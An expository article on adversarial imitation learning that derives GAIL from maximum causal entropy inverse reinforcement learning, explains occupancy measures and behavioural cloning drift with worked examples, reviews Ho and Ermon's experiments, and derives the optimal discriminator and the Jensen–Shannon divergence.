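# Adversarial imitation learning and its generalisation theory: from GAIL to neural network distances

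## Learning a task from demonstrations without a reward signal

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Adversarial imitation learning methods train a policy, which chooses actions, against a discriminator, which scores behaviour by its resemblance to the expert's. Training adjusts the policy to raise its score and the discriminator to separate the policy's behaviour from the recordings more sharply. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known of these methods, GAIL. The theory of these methods concerns how many recordings, and how much practice in the environment, the policy needs to do nearly as well as the expert.

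The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody can write that function well. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, point to driving and to robots in unstructured surroundings, where no list of rules or rewards covers every situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can quickly demonstrate but would struggle to express as a formula. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add that a learner with demonstrations does not have to discover good behaviour by exploring, so training tends to need less data and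 to be more stable.

### Decision processes, policies and value

The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ….

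The expert is an unknown policy, and a demonstration is one of its trajectories without the rewards. Many analyses, including *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assume that the demonstrations are drawn independently from the same expert. The expert need not perform well. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy, so their guarantees compare the learner with that expert rather than with the best possible policy.

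The value J(π) of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, and the value gap is the expert's value minus the learner's. Because the learner never sees the reward that defines this gap, a guarantee on the gap should hold for any reward, or at least for every reward in some broad class.

Papers in this field add up reward in three ways. With a finite horizon, an episode lasts H steps and the value is the expected sum of H rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the process runs for ever and the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) calls the effective planning horizon; a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. With a long-run average, the value is the mean reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. *On Computation and Generalization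 of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention. Because the scales differ, a gap of 0.01 per step in the average convention is a gap of about 1 at an effective horizon of 100, so a bound is not stronger just because it has no horizon in it.

Results also depend on what the learner can use besides the recordings. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study a learner that has only the recordings, one that also knows the transition probabilities exactly, and one that can query the expert while acting. GAIL works in a fourth setting, where the learner has a fixed set of recordings and no further access to the expert, but can run its own policy in the environment and observe the states that follow, without any reward.

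### Behavioural cloning and how it drifts

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats them as a labelled dataset. Each recorded state is an input, and the expert's action in that state is the label. The learner then fits a policy by minimising

−Σ log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs, which raises the probability of the actions the expert took. Nothing in the procedure requires running the policy in the environment. This makes cloning cheap, and it would be wrong to think of it as a straw man: Foster and colleagues describe it as the dominant method for learning from a fixed set of recordings.

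Behavioural cloning is weak because the learner trains on states reached by the expert's choices, but its own choices determine the states it meets when it runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this breaks the usual supervised learning assumption that training and test examples come independently from one distribution. One wrong action can put the learner in a state that no demonstration contains. With no example of how to recover, it can make further mistakes that take it even farther from the demonstrated states. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. Competent drivers stay close to the middle of the road, so their data contained almost no examples of returning from the edge.

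Rajaraman and colleagues give a rough calculation of the loss. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the learner then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the expected loss is about 37 steps. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be one step.

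That account is pessimistic, because in many environments a mistake does little lasting harm, and Foster and colleagues have since shown that the classical bounds overstate how much a long horizon must hurt cloning with the logarithmic loss above. The mismatch is still real, and *Physical AI* concludes that in present-day robotics a low error on the recorded actions does not guarantee success when the robot runs, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet.

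### The occupancy measure

Cloning compares actions, and only on the expert's states. Adversarial methods compare a larger object that includes the states as well. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair. In the discounted convention it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the numbers sum to 1. There is a more physical way to picture it. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020) uses the fact that ρ is also the long-run distribution of a modified process which, at every step, jumps back to a starting state with probability 1 − γ, provided that process settles down at all. The discounted and the average-reward conventions are therefore closer relatives than they look.

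The occupancy measure matters because value depends on the policy through it alone. The value is the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). Writing out the expectation and collecting all the terms that belong to the same pair (s, a) gives

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a),

with the sum now running over pairs instead of time steps. For a fixed reward this is linear in ρ. The value gap is the same expression with the difference of the two occupancy measures in place of ρ. If the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the gap is zero under every reward function, including the one the learner never saw. The converse holds too: if the two measures differ at some pair, a reward that pays 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere produces a difference in value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives the approximate version as the motive for a whole group of imitation algorithms: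 close occupancy measures mean similar long-term reward.

The other conventions have the same identity with a different factor in front.

| Convention | Occupancy measure of a pair | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon H | Probability of the pair, averaged over the H steps | H × mean reward under ρ |
| Discount factor γ | Probability of the pair, averaged with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ | 1/(1 − γ) × mean reward under ρ |
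| Long-run average | Probability of the pair once the process has settled | mean reward under ρ |

The finite-horizon row applies only when the reward is the same at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues let it vary, so their analysis needs a separate distribution for each step instead of one averaged measure. Ho and Ermon omit the factor 1 − γ, so their occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ), and they use costs where most later papers use rewards.

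Not every distribution over pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy, since the environment limits where a policy can go. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the restriction as conservation of probability mass. Write ρ(s) for the total over actions in state s, and p₀(s) for the probability of starting there. Then

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s̃, ã) P(s | s̃, ã),

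where the sum runs over all pairs (s̃, ã) from which the process might arrive. Visits to a state come either from starting in it or from flowing into it. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and this is why Ho and Ermon move from policies to occupancy measures: an awkward search over policies becomes a convex problem.

The policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure, since dividing ρ(s, a) by ρ(s) gives π(a | s). Ho and Ermon state this as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which is slightly too strong because the division is undefined where ρ(s) is zero. The occupancy measure therefore determines the policy only on the states the policy visits. Zhu and colleagues include the missing condition.

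### A car with two states

A small invented example illustrates these quantities. A car is either in its lane or on the verge. It has two actions: left, which puts it in the lane from either state, and right, which puts it on the verge. The car starts in the lane, each step in the lane gives a reward of 1, each step on the verge gives 0, and γ is 0.99. The expert always goes left, so its demonstrations contain only the state-action pair (lane, left), repeated until the recording ends.

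Suppose two learners have cloned this expert almost perfectly. In the lane, both go left with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01. The recordings don't show what to do on the verge. One learner happens to go right there every time and stays stuck, while the other goes left and returns to the lane at once.

Let x be the share of discounted time that a learner spends in the lane. The stuck learner is in the lane only at the start or after a correct action in the lane, so x = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99x, which gives x = 0.5025. The returning learner also moves back to the lane after every step on the verge, so x = 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.99x + 1 − x), which gives x = 0.9902. Multiplying these shares by the action probabilities gives the remaining values.

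| | Expert | Stuck learner | Returning learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, left | 1 | 0.4975 | 0.9803 |
| Lane, right | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 |
| Verge, left | 0 | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Verge, right | 0 | 0.4975 | 0 |
| Value | 100 | 50.25 | 99.02 |

Both learners have the same cloning loss, −log 0.99 or about 0.01 per recorded step, and no amount of further data from this expert would separate them. Yet one loses half the expert's value and the other about one per cent. Their occupancy measures, however, differ visibly. The same columns also give the value under any other reward. If the reward were 1 for every left turn, wherever the car was, the expert's value would be 100 and the learners' values would be 49.75 and 99.01.

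Both verge entries in the expert's column are zero, so an expert who would steer back to the road and one who would drive on into the field have identical occupancy measures.

### Whole trajectories and averaged visits

An occupancy measure is a summary of a more detailed object, the trajectory distribution, which gives the probability of each entire sequence:

p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

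The occupancy measure is the joint distribution of the state and action at each time step, averaged over time. In statistical terms, it is an averaged marginal of the trajectory distribution.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) make a good case in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that imitation should match the distribution of whole trajectories. They also prove that an f-divergence (a measure of difference built from the ratio of two probabilities) is at least as large between two trajectory distributions as between the corresponding averaged state-action distributions, or occupancy measures. Two policies with close trajectory distributions therefore also have close occupancy measures, but the converse can fail.

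Most adversarial methods still match occupancy measures, mainly because matching trajectory distributions requires more data. Ke and colleagues note that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. The car above has four state-action pairs, but over 100 steps it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of states, about 10³⁰. Ten demonstrations of 100 steps supply a thousand visits to state-action pairs, though not independent ones, and only ten draws from the trajectory distribution. Since value depends only on the occupancy measure, the extra detail in the trajectory distribution does not help reduce the value gap.

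Cloning is an exception. Dividing the expert's probability of a trajectory by the learner's cancels the starting and transition probabilities, which are the same in both, and leaves only ratios of action probabilities. Ke and colleagues use this to show that cloning with the logarithmic loss minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two trajectory distributions, which is the average log-ratio under the expert. So cloning does match whole trajectories in a sense, without any knowledge of the environment. But the divergence averages only over the expert's trajectories, so it gives the stuck car and the returning car the same score.

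Averaging visits into an occupancy measure discards their order. Zhu and colleagues call the state-only version for a single recording a "bag of states", because it records which states appeared but not when. Consider a machine with one state and two buttons. An expert who tosses a coin once and then presses the same button all day has the same occupancy measure as an expert who tosses before every press, although the first never switches buttons during the day and the second often does. If an expert chooses actions from the current state alone, matching the occupancy measure exactly loses nothing, because it determines the policy on every visited state and therefore the distribution of trajectories. The loss appears when the expert's choices also depend on the past, or when the match is only approximate.

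### Two senses of generalisation

Papers on imitation use the word "generalisation" in two senses. In the statistical sense, it concerns whether a policy that looks close to the expert on a finite number of demonstrations is also close to the expert's true behaviour in the same environment. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a policy generalises with error ε if, with high probability, its distance from the recorded demonstrations differs by at most ε from its distance to the expert's true behaviour. Even a poor policy can meet this definition, because it only requires the distance to be measured accurately. A useful guarantee therefore also needs training to make the measured distance small.

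The other achievement is transfer to a changed environment, such as a different road surface or a robot arm with a heavier hand. Zare and colleagues list such differences between the expert's domain and the learner's among the field's open challenges. The drift of a cloned policy is a separate problem, though writers often call both "distribution shift". In drift, the environment stays fixed and the learner's own actions lead the learner into unfamiliar states.

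Most theorems about adversarial imitation concern generalisation in the statistical sense, and Chen and colleagues state that they hold the transition probabilities fixed. Those probabilities appear in the conservation equation for ρ, so changing them changes the occupancy measure of every policy that uses the affected transitions, and two policies that matched before may no longer match. In the car example, suppose a third learner always steers left in the lane and right on the verge. In the original environment it never reaches the verge, so its occupancy measure equals the expert's and its value gap is zero. Now suppose a crosswind pushes a car that steers left in the lane onto the verge one time in a hundred. An expert who would steer back has a value of 99.02, while the learner's value drops to 50.25.

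## How generative adversarial imitation learning works

When a task has millions of state-action pairs, or a continuum of them, no realistic set of recordings can determine every entry of the expert's occupancy measure. The methods that led to GAIL instead matched a short summary of the measure. They were inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. They were slow because they solved a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they revised the estimated reward.

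### Matching feature expectations

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) start from a list of what matters in a task. For driving, the list covers collisions, lane choice and leaving the road. Each item becomes a feature, a function φᵢ(s) with values between 0 and 1. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of k such features, with unknown weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

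A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of the features,

μ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ),

which is a list of k numbers. Applying the weights to this list gives the policy's value, w · μ(π). If the learner's list lies within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, the two values differ by at most ε whatever the weights are, so the learner can match the expert's performance without ever identifying the true reward. The list is a compressed occupancy measure. With a separate feature for every state-action pair it would be the whole occupancy measure, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), and could express any reward.

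The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and builds a collection by repeating two steps. It first finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy in the collection by the widest margin, the same calculation a support vector machine uses to separate one point from a group. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The learner can then draw a policy at random from the collection at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's.

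Computing the best policy is the expensive part, and the proven limit on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than k. Abbeel and Ng also prove that

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough with probability 1 − δ. For 15 features, a gap of 5 per cent of the largest possible value and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 77,000 demonstrations. Their driving simulator had 15 features, and they gave the algorithm one two-minute recording of each driving style. After 30 rounds they picked a policy by inspection, and it resembled the recording for all five styles, including one that consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. In that style the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the recording and 0.133 under the learned policy. The test had no true reward to score against, so it says little about value. It does suggest that the worst-case formula asks for far more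 data than an easy task needs.

### A game over the reward weights

In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies. An opponent picks the feature weights, and tries to make the learner look as bad as possible beside the expert. The learner's payoff is

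w · μ(π) − w · μ_E,

where μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how good or bad.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. After each round, it shrinks the weights of the features on which the learner compares well with the expert, so those on which the learner does worse carry relatively more weight. The next policy is the best response to the new weights. This reduces the growth in the number of rounds from k log k to log k, where k is the number of features, but every round still requires solving for an optimal policy.

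The game also lets the learner outperform the expert if some policy scores higher than the expert on every feature. Matching feature expectations doesn't allow this, because it keeps the learner's value from being either higher or lower than the expert's, so a poor expert produces an equally poor learner. The improvement depends on the designer knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, since the demonstrations alone don't show which behaviour is good.

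### Breaking ties with entropy

Matching the expert's features does not determine a unique policy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies and mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations, and that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. From the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

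They tested the idea on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. The learned model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

In an environment with random transitions, the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the policy. Maximising it would favour actions with uncertain outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show by splitting the entropy into the two parts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the policy's part, the causal entropy. In the discounted form that GAIL uses, it is

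H(π) = expected value of −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

For a given reward r, the policy that maximises value plus causal entropy comes from a procedure called soft value iteration. With a finite horizon it works backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Ordinary value iteration would take the maximum over actions in the middle line. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, so better actions are more likely but none is impossible. Two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, for example, get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. An expert's occasional lapse is therefore improbable under this model, whereas a model of a perfect expert would have to rule it out. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the method on five imperfect flights they had generated, in which a simulated helicopter tried to hover. An earlier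 method produced a poor controller because it looked for a cost function that made those flights optimal, and none existed. The causal entropy method produced a controller that performed at least as well as the flights.

The method fits the reward weights by moving them in the direction of the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. After each update, it must rerun soft value iteration over all states, using known transition probabilities. *Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* yields a single well-defined policy but needs as much computation per round as its predecessors. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) identifies this repeated solving, along with fitting the reward, as the main computational burden of inverse reinforcement learning.

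### From two stages to one

Ho and Ermon asked which policy results from running maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning over all possible cost functions and then running reinforcement learning on the learned cost. A formula that described this policy directly would make the two stages unnecessary.

The derivation uses a cost c(s, a), which is a reward with the sign reversed, and the unnormalised occupancy measures ρ_π and ρ_E of the learner and expert. A policy's total expected cost is then Σ ρ_π c over all state-action pairs. There are so many possible cost functions that the fit to a finite set of recordings would be arbitrary, so the derivation adds a regulariser ψ(c), a convex function that penalises some cost functions more than others.

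The inverse stage looks for the cost that solves

max over c of { min over π of [Σ ρ_π c − λH(π)] − Σ ρ_E c − ψ(c) }.

The bracket is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve under c, after subtracting an entropy bonus weighted by λ. Subtracting the expert's cost favours a c under which the expert has a low cost compared with the best competing policy. The second stage finds the policy that minimises Σ ρ_π c − λH(π) for the chosen c.

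Both stages work on the same function of a policy and a cost,

L(π, c) = Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) − λH(π).

The inverse stage takes the minimum over policies inside a maximum over costs. Ho and Ermon show that the order does not matter. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and causal entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure, so L is convex in ρ_π and concave in c. A minimax theorem then implies that both orders give the same value and that the solution is a saddle point, where the policy and the cost are each the best response to the other. The inverse stage finds the cost at that point, and reinforcement learning on that cost finds the policy.

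One can therefore do the maximisation over c first. The terms that contain c are Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c), and the largest value they can take has a name in convex analysis. It is the convex conjugate of ψ, evaluated at the difference between the occupancy measures:

ψ*(x) = max over c of { Σ x c − ψ(c) }.

What remains is a problem about the policy alone:

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − λH(π).

For example, if ψ(c) is half the sum of the squared costs, the best choice for a given difference x is c = x. This assigns a positive cost wherever the learner goes more often than the expert and a negative cost wherever it goes less often. The conjugate is then half the squared Euclidean distance between the two occupancy measures. Choosing the regulariser, which penalises cost functions, therefore amounts to choosing a distance between behaviours.

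The entropy term's strict concavity makes the policy at the saddle point unique. Suppose λ is zero and ψ is constant. A cost of zero everywhere then solves the inverse stage, and since every policy is optimal under that cost, the second stage can return any policy. Minimising ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) directly would still return the expert's occupancy measure. So without entropy the one-stage problem still makes sense, but it is no longer equivalent to the two-stage procedure. This matters in practice because Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in eight of their nine experiments.

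### What the regulariser decides

The older methods are special cases in which ψ is zero inside a chosen class of cost functions and infinite outside it, which restricts the search to that class. The conjugate of ψ is then the largest difference in expected cost between learner and expert over all cost functions in the class.

| Regulariser ψ(c) | What ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) measures | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
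| Zero for every c | Zero if the measures are equal, infinite if not | Exact matching |
| Zero for weighted sums of features whose weights have Euclidean length at most 1, infinite otherwise | Euclidean distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng |
| Zero for weighted averages of features, infinite otherwise | Largest excess cost on any one feature | Syed and Schapire |
| Mean of −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's pairs if c is negative everywhere, infinite otherwise | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to scale and a constant | GAIL |

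Exact matching fails with finite data because most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the recordings, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly could never visit those pairs. The feature-based classes avoid this problem because k averages are much easier to estimate, but they can't detect differences that the features leave out. If the only feature recorded whether a car was in its lane, a car that swerved within the lane would match one that drove straight. Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that could distinguish any two occupancy measures and still allow the learner to visit unseen pairs.

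The last row of the table looks odd, but the conjugate explains it. For a single state-action pair, the quantity to maximise over c is

(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E (−c − log(1 − eᶜ)) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ).

Since c is negative, eᶜ lies between 0 and 1, and one can rename it 1 − D. The expression becomes

ρ_π log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D.

Summed over all pairs, this is the negative of the logistic loss of a classifier that assigns each pair a probability D of coming from the expert. Searching for the worst cost function therefore means training this classifier, the discriminator.

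For each pair the best value is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the expert's share of the visits. Substituting this into the sum, with both measures normalised, gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are equal and log 2 when they have no pair in common. Ho and Ermon sum the two terms instead of averaging them, so their divergence is twice as large. The same construction with other classification losses produces other f-divergences.

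The regulariser is smallest at c = −log 2, where D is one half. It therefore pulls the cost on the expert's data towards the value at which the discriminator cannot distinguish the two sources. Because it is an average over the demonstrations, it also changes with the data, unlike the fixed feature classes.

Later methods keep this two-part objective but change its parts. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) lists several with the same set-up, including one by Torabi and colleagues that learns from recordings of states without actions. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) places IQ-Learn and LS-IQ in the same line of work. IQ-Learn represents reward and policy with a single function, and LS-IQ penalises the squared reward averaged over a mixture of expert and learner behaviour.

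### The training loop

Computing the exact optimum over D requires both occupancy measures, which are unknown. GAIL uses samples in place of the occupancy measures and represents the discriminator and the policy with neural networks. This gives it the structure of a generative adversarial network, a 2014 method in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

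An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient because its output goes straight into the discriminator. In imitation learning, however, the states that follow the policy's actions depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown. The learner cannot differentiate through them, so it treats the discriminator's output as a reward and uses reinforcement learning.

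Training starts from an initial policy and an initial discriminator, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits. The environment supplies no reward.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator to increase the mean of log D(s, a) over the expert's pairs plus the mean of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the learner's. This is logistic regression with the label 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner.
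3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is the cost c = log(1 − D) from the derivation with its sign reversed. Adding up the discounted rewards along each trajectory gives an estimate of how much reward follows each action.
4. Take one step on the policy that makes actions followed by more reward more likely, plus a term for entropy if λ is above zero. The original algorithm uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities may move in one step, because the estimates from step 3 are noisy.

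GAIL needs less computation than its predecessors because it takes a single policy step where they solved for an optimal policy. Ho and Ermon took the method of alternating policy and cost updates from an earlier algorithm they developed with Jayesh Gupta, which used linear cost functions. Their saddle-point proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and a search over all policies and cost functions. It doesn't cover single steps or neural networks, so it doesn't establish whether GAIL's training loop reaches the saddle point.

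The original paper uses the opposite convention from these formulas. Ho and Ermon let a high D mean "learner". Their discriminator step increases the mean of log D over the learner's pairs plus the mean of log(1 − D) over the expert's, and their policy minimises the cost log D. Replacing D with 1 − D converts one version into the other. Minimising log D with a discriminator that is high for the expert would train the policy to avoid whatever the expert does.

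The car from the previous section shows what the loop adds to cloning. The stuck learner, which always steers right on the verge, has a normalised occupancy measure of 0.4975 at the pair (lane, left), compared with 1 for the expert. The best discriminator between the learner and the expert has D = 1/(1 + 0.4975), or about 0.67, at that pair and zero at the learner's other pairs. The reward is therefore about 1.10 for steering left in the lane and zero for everything else the learner does.

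Now suppose the learner happens to steer left on the verge. It returns to the lane and begins to earn 1.10 per step, whereas steering right would have earned nothing. The policy update makes steering left on the verge more likely, although no demonstration shows a car there. But the learner has to try the action first, and a policy that steered right on the verge with probability exactly 1 would never do so. GAIL therefore depends on some randomness in the policy for the learner to get back to the expert's states.

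The reward changes as the policy improves. When the learner matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs one half at every state-action pair they visit, so the reward is log 2 at all of them. Because this final reward is constant over the expert's behaviour, it would be a poor description of the task for training another learner from scratch.

### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car). The other six used the MuJoCo physics simulator and ranged from Reacher, a simple arm, to Humanoid, which has a 376-dimensional state and 17-dimensional actions. For each task, they trained an expert with TRPO on the true cost function, then gave the imitation algorithms recordings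 of the expert but not the cost function.

The recordings were small, with about 50 state-action pairs in each demonstration. The imitators received between 1 and 10 demonstrations on the classic tasks, between 4 and 25 on most of the MuJoCo tasks, and 80, 160 or 240 on Humanoid. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two versions of the earlier algorithm with linear costs, one using Abbeel and Ng's class of cost functions and the other using Syed and Schapire's. All methods used the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and GAIL and the two linear methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment.

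These are the mean scores on five of the MuJoCo tasks with the smallest and the largest sets of demonstrations. Higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Linear, Abbeel and Ng | Linear, Syed and Schapire | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
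| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL's advantage was largest with few demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, GAIL matched the expert with only four recordings, about 200 state-action pairs, while behavioural cloning did worse than a random policy. The linear methods did well on Hopper, which suggests that their features captured what mattered for that task. On Ant they scored far below the −70 of a random policy, so matching the wrong features can make a policy worse than if it had not been trained.

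Cloning nearly matched or beat GAIL on several tasks. On Ant with 11 demonstrations, it scored 3,066 against GAIL's 3,307, a difference much smaller than the spread between episodes. On Hopper, it came close to GAIL with 25 demonstrations. On Reacher, it was clearly better when there were few demonstrations. With four, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67, compared with −4 for the expert and −43 for a random policy. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's. With 11 demonstrations, the two methods scored about the same.

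The paper slightly overstates its results on the classic tasks by saying that GAIL always beat all three baselines. On the pole-balancing task, the linear methods mostly tied with GAIL at the maximum score of 200. On Mountain Car, the method using Abbeel and Ng's costs scored slightly higher than GAIL at three of the four data sizes.

The results on the larger tasks are less reliable. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs on the classic tasks and Reacher, but for the others they report only averages over 50 episodes, apparently from one trained policy per entry. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18. More data should not lower the score, so the drop is probably due to chance in a single training run. The gaps on HalfCheetah and Humanoid are too large and consistent to be explained by chance, but small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

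GAIL needed few demonstrations but a great deal of interaction with the environment. It collected 1.5 million state-action pairs on each classic task, 10 million on Reacher, 25 million on each of the next four tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. On HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, it collected about 125,000 pairs for every expert pair. Ho and Ermon said the total was roughly what TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost function. They expected that starting from a cloned policy would shorten training considerably, since cloning needs no interaction.

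## How a discriminator measures the distance between two policies

GAIL's discriminator supplies the learner's reward and also measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The more reliably it can separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, the further apart the two occupancy measures are. Which distance it measures depends on the loss function used to train it and on the functions it can represent.

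A small example with three state-action pairs is enough to compare the distances. The expert visits the pairs with frequencies ρ_E = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the learner visits them with frequencies ρ_π = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The learner visits pair 1 as often as the expert does, visits pair 2 half as often, and spends a quarter of its time at pair 3, where the expert never goes.

### The best possible discriminator

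The previous section stated the formula for GAIL's best discriminator and its link to the Jensen–Shannon divergence without deriving them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the derivation for generated images, and it applies to occupancy measures without change. The discriminator maximises

Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D),

where the sums run over state-action pairs. If D can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pair, independently of its values elsewhere, each pair is a separate problem. The derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), which is zero only at

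D* = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π).

Both terms are concave in D, so this is the maximum. In the example, D* is 1/2, 2/3 and 0. If we choose between the two policies with a fair coin flip and draw one pair from the chosen policy, D* is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the pair came from the expert.

To find the value of the maximum, write m for the midpoint (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2. Then D* = ρ_E/(2m) and 1 − D* = ρ_π/(2m). Each factor of 2 contributes −log 2, and the objective becomes

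Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E/m) + Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π/m) − log 4.

The two sums together are twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the example, the three pairs contribute −0.693, −0.477 and 0. Adding log 4 to their total gives 0.216, so the divergence is half of that, 0.108.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured here in nats, is the information that one sampled pair gives about the coin toss. One bit is log 2, or about 0.693 nats, so a single pair from the example gives about 0.16 bits.

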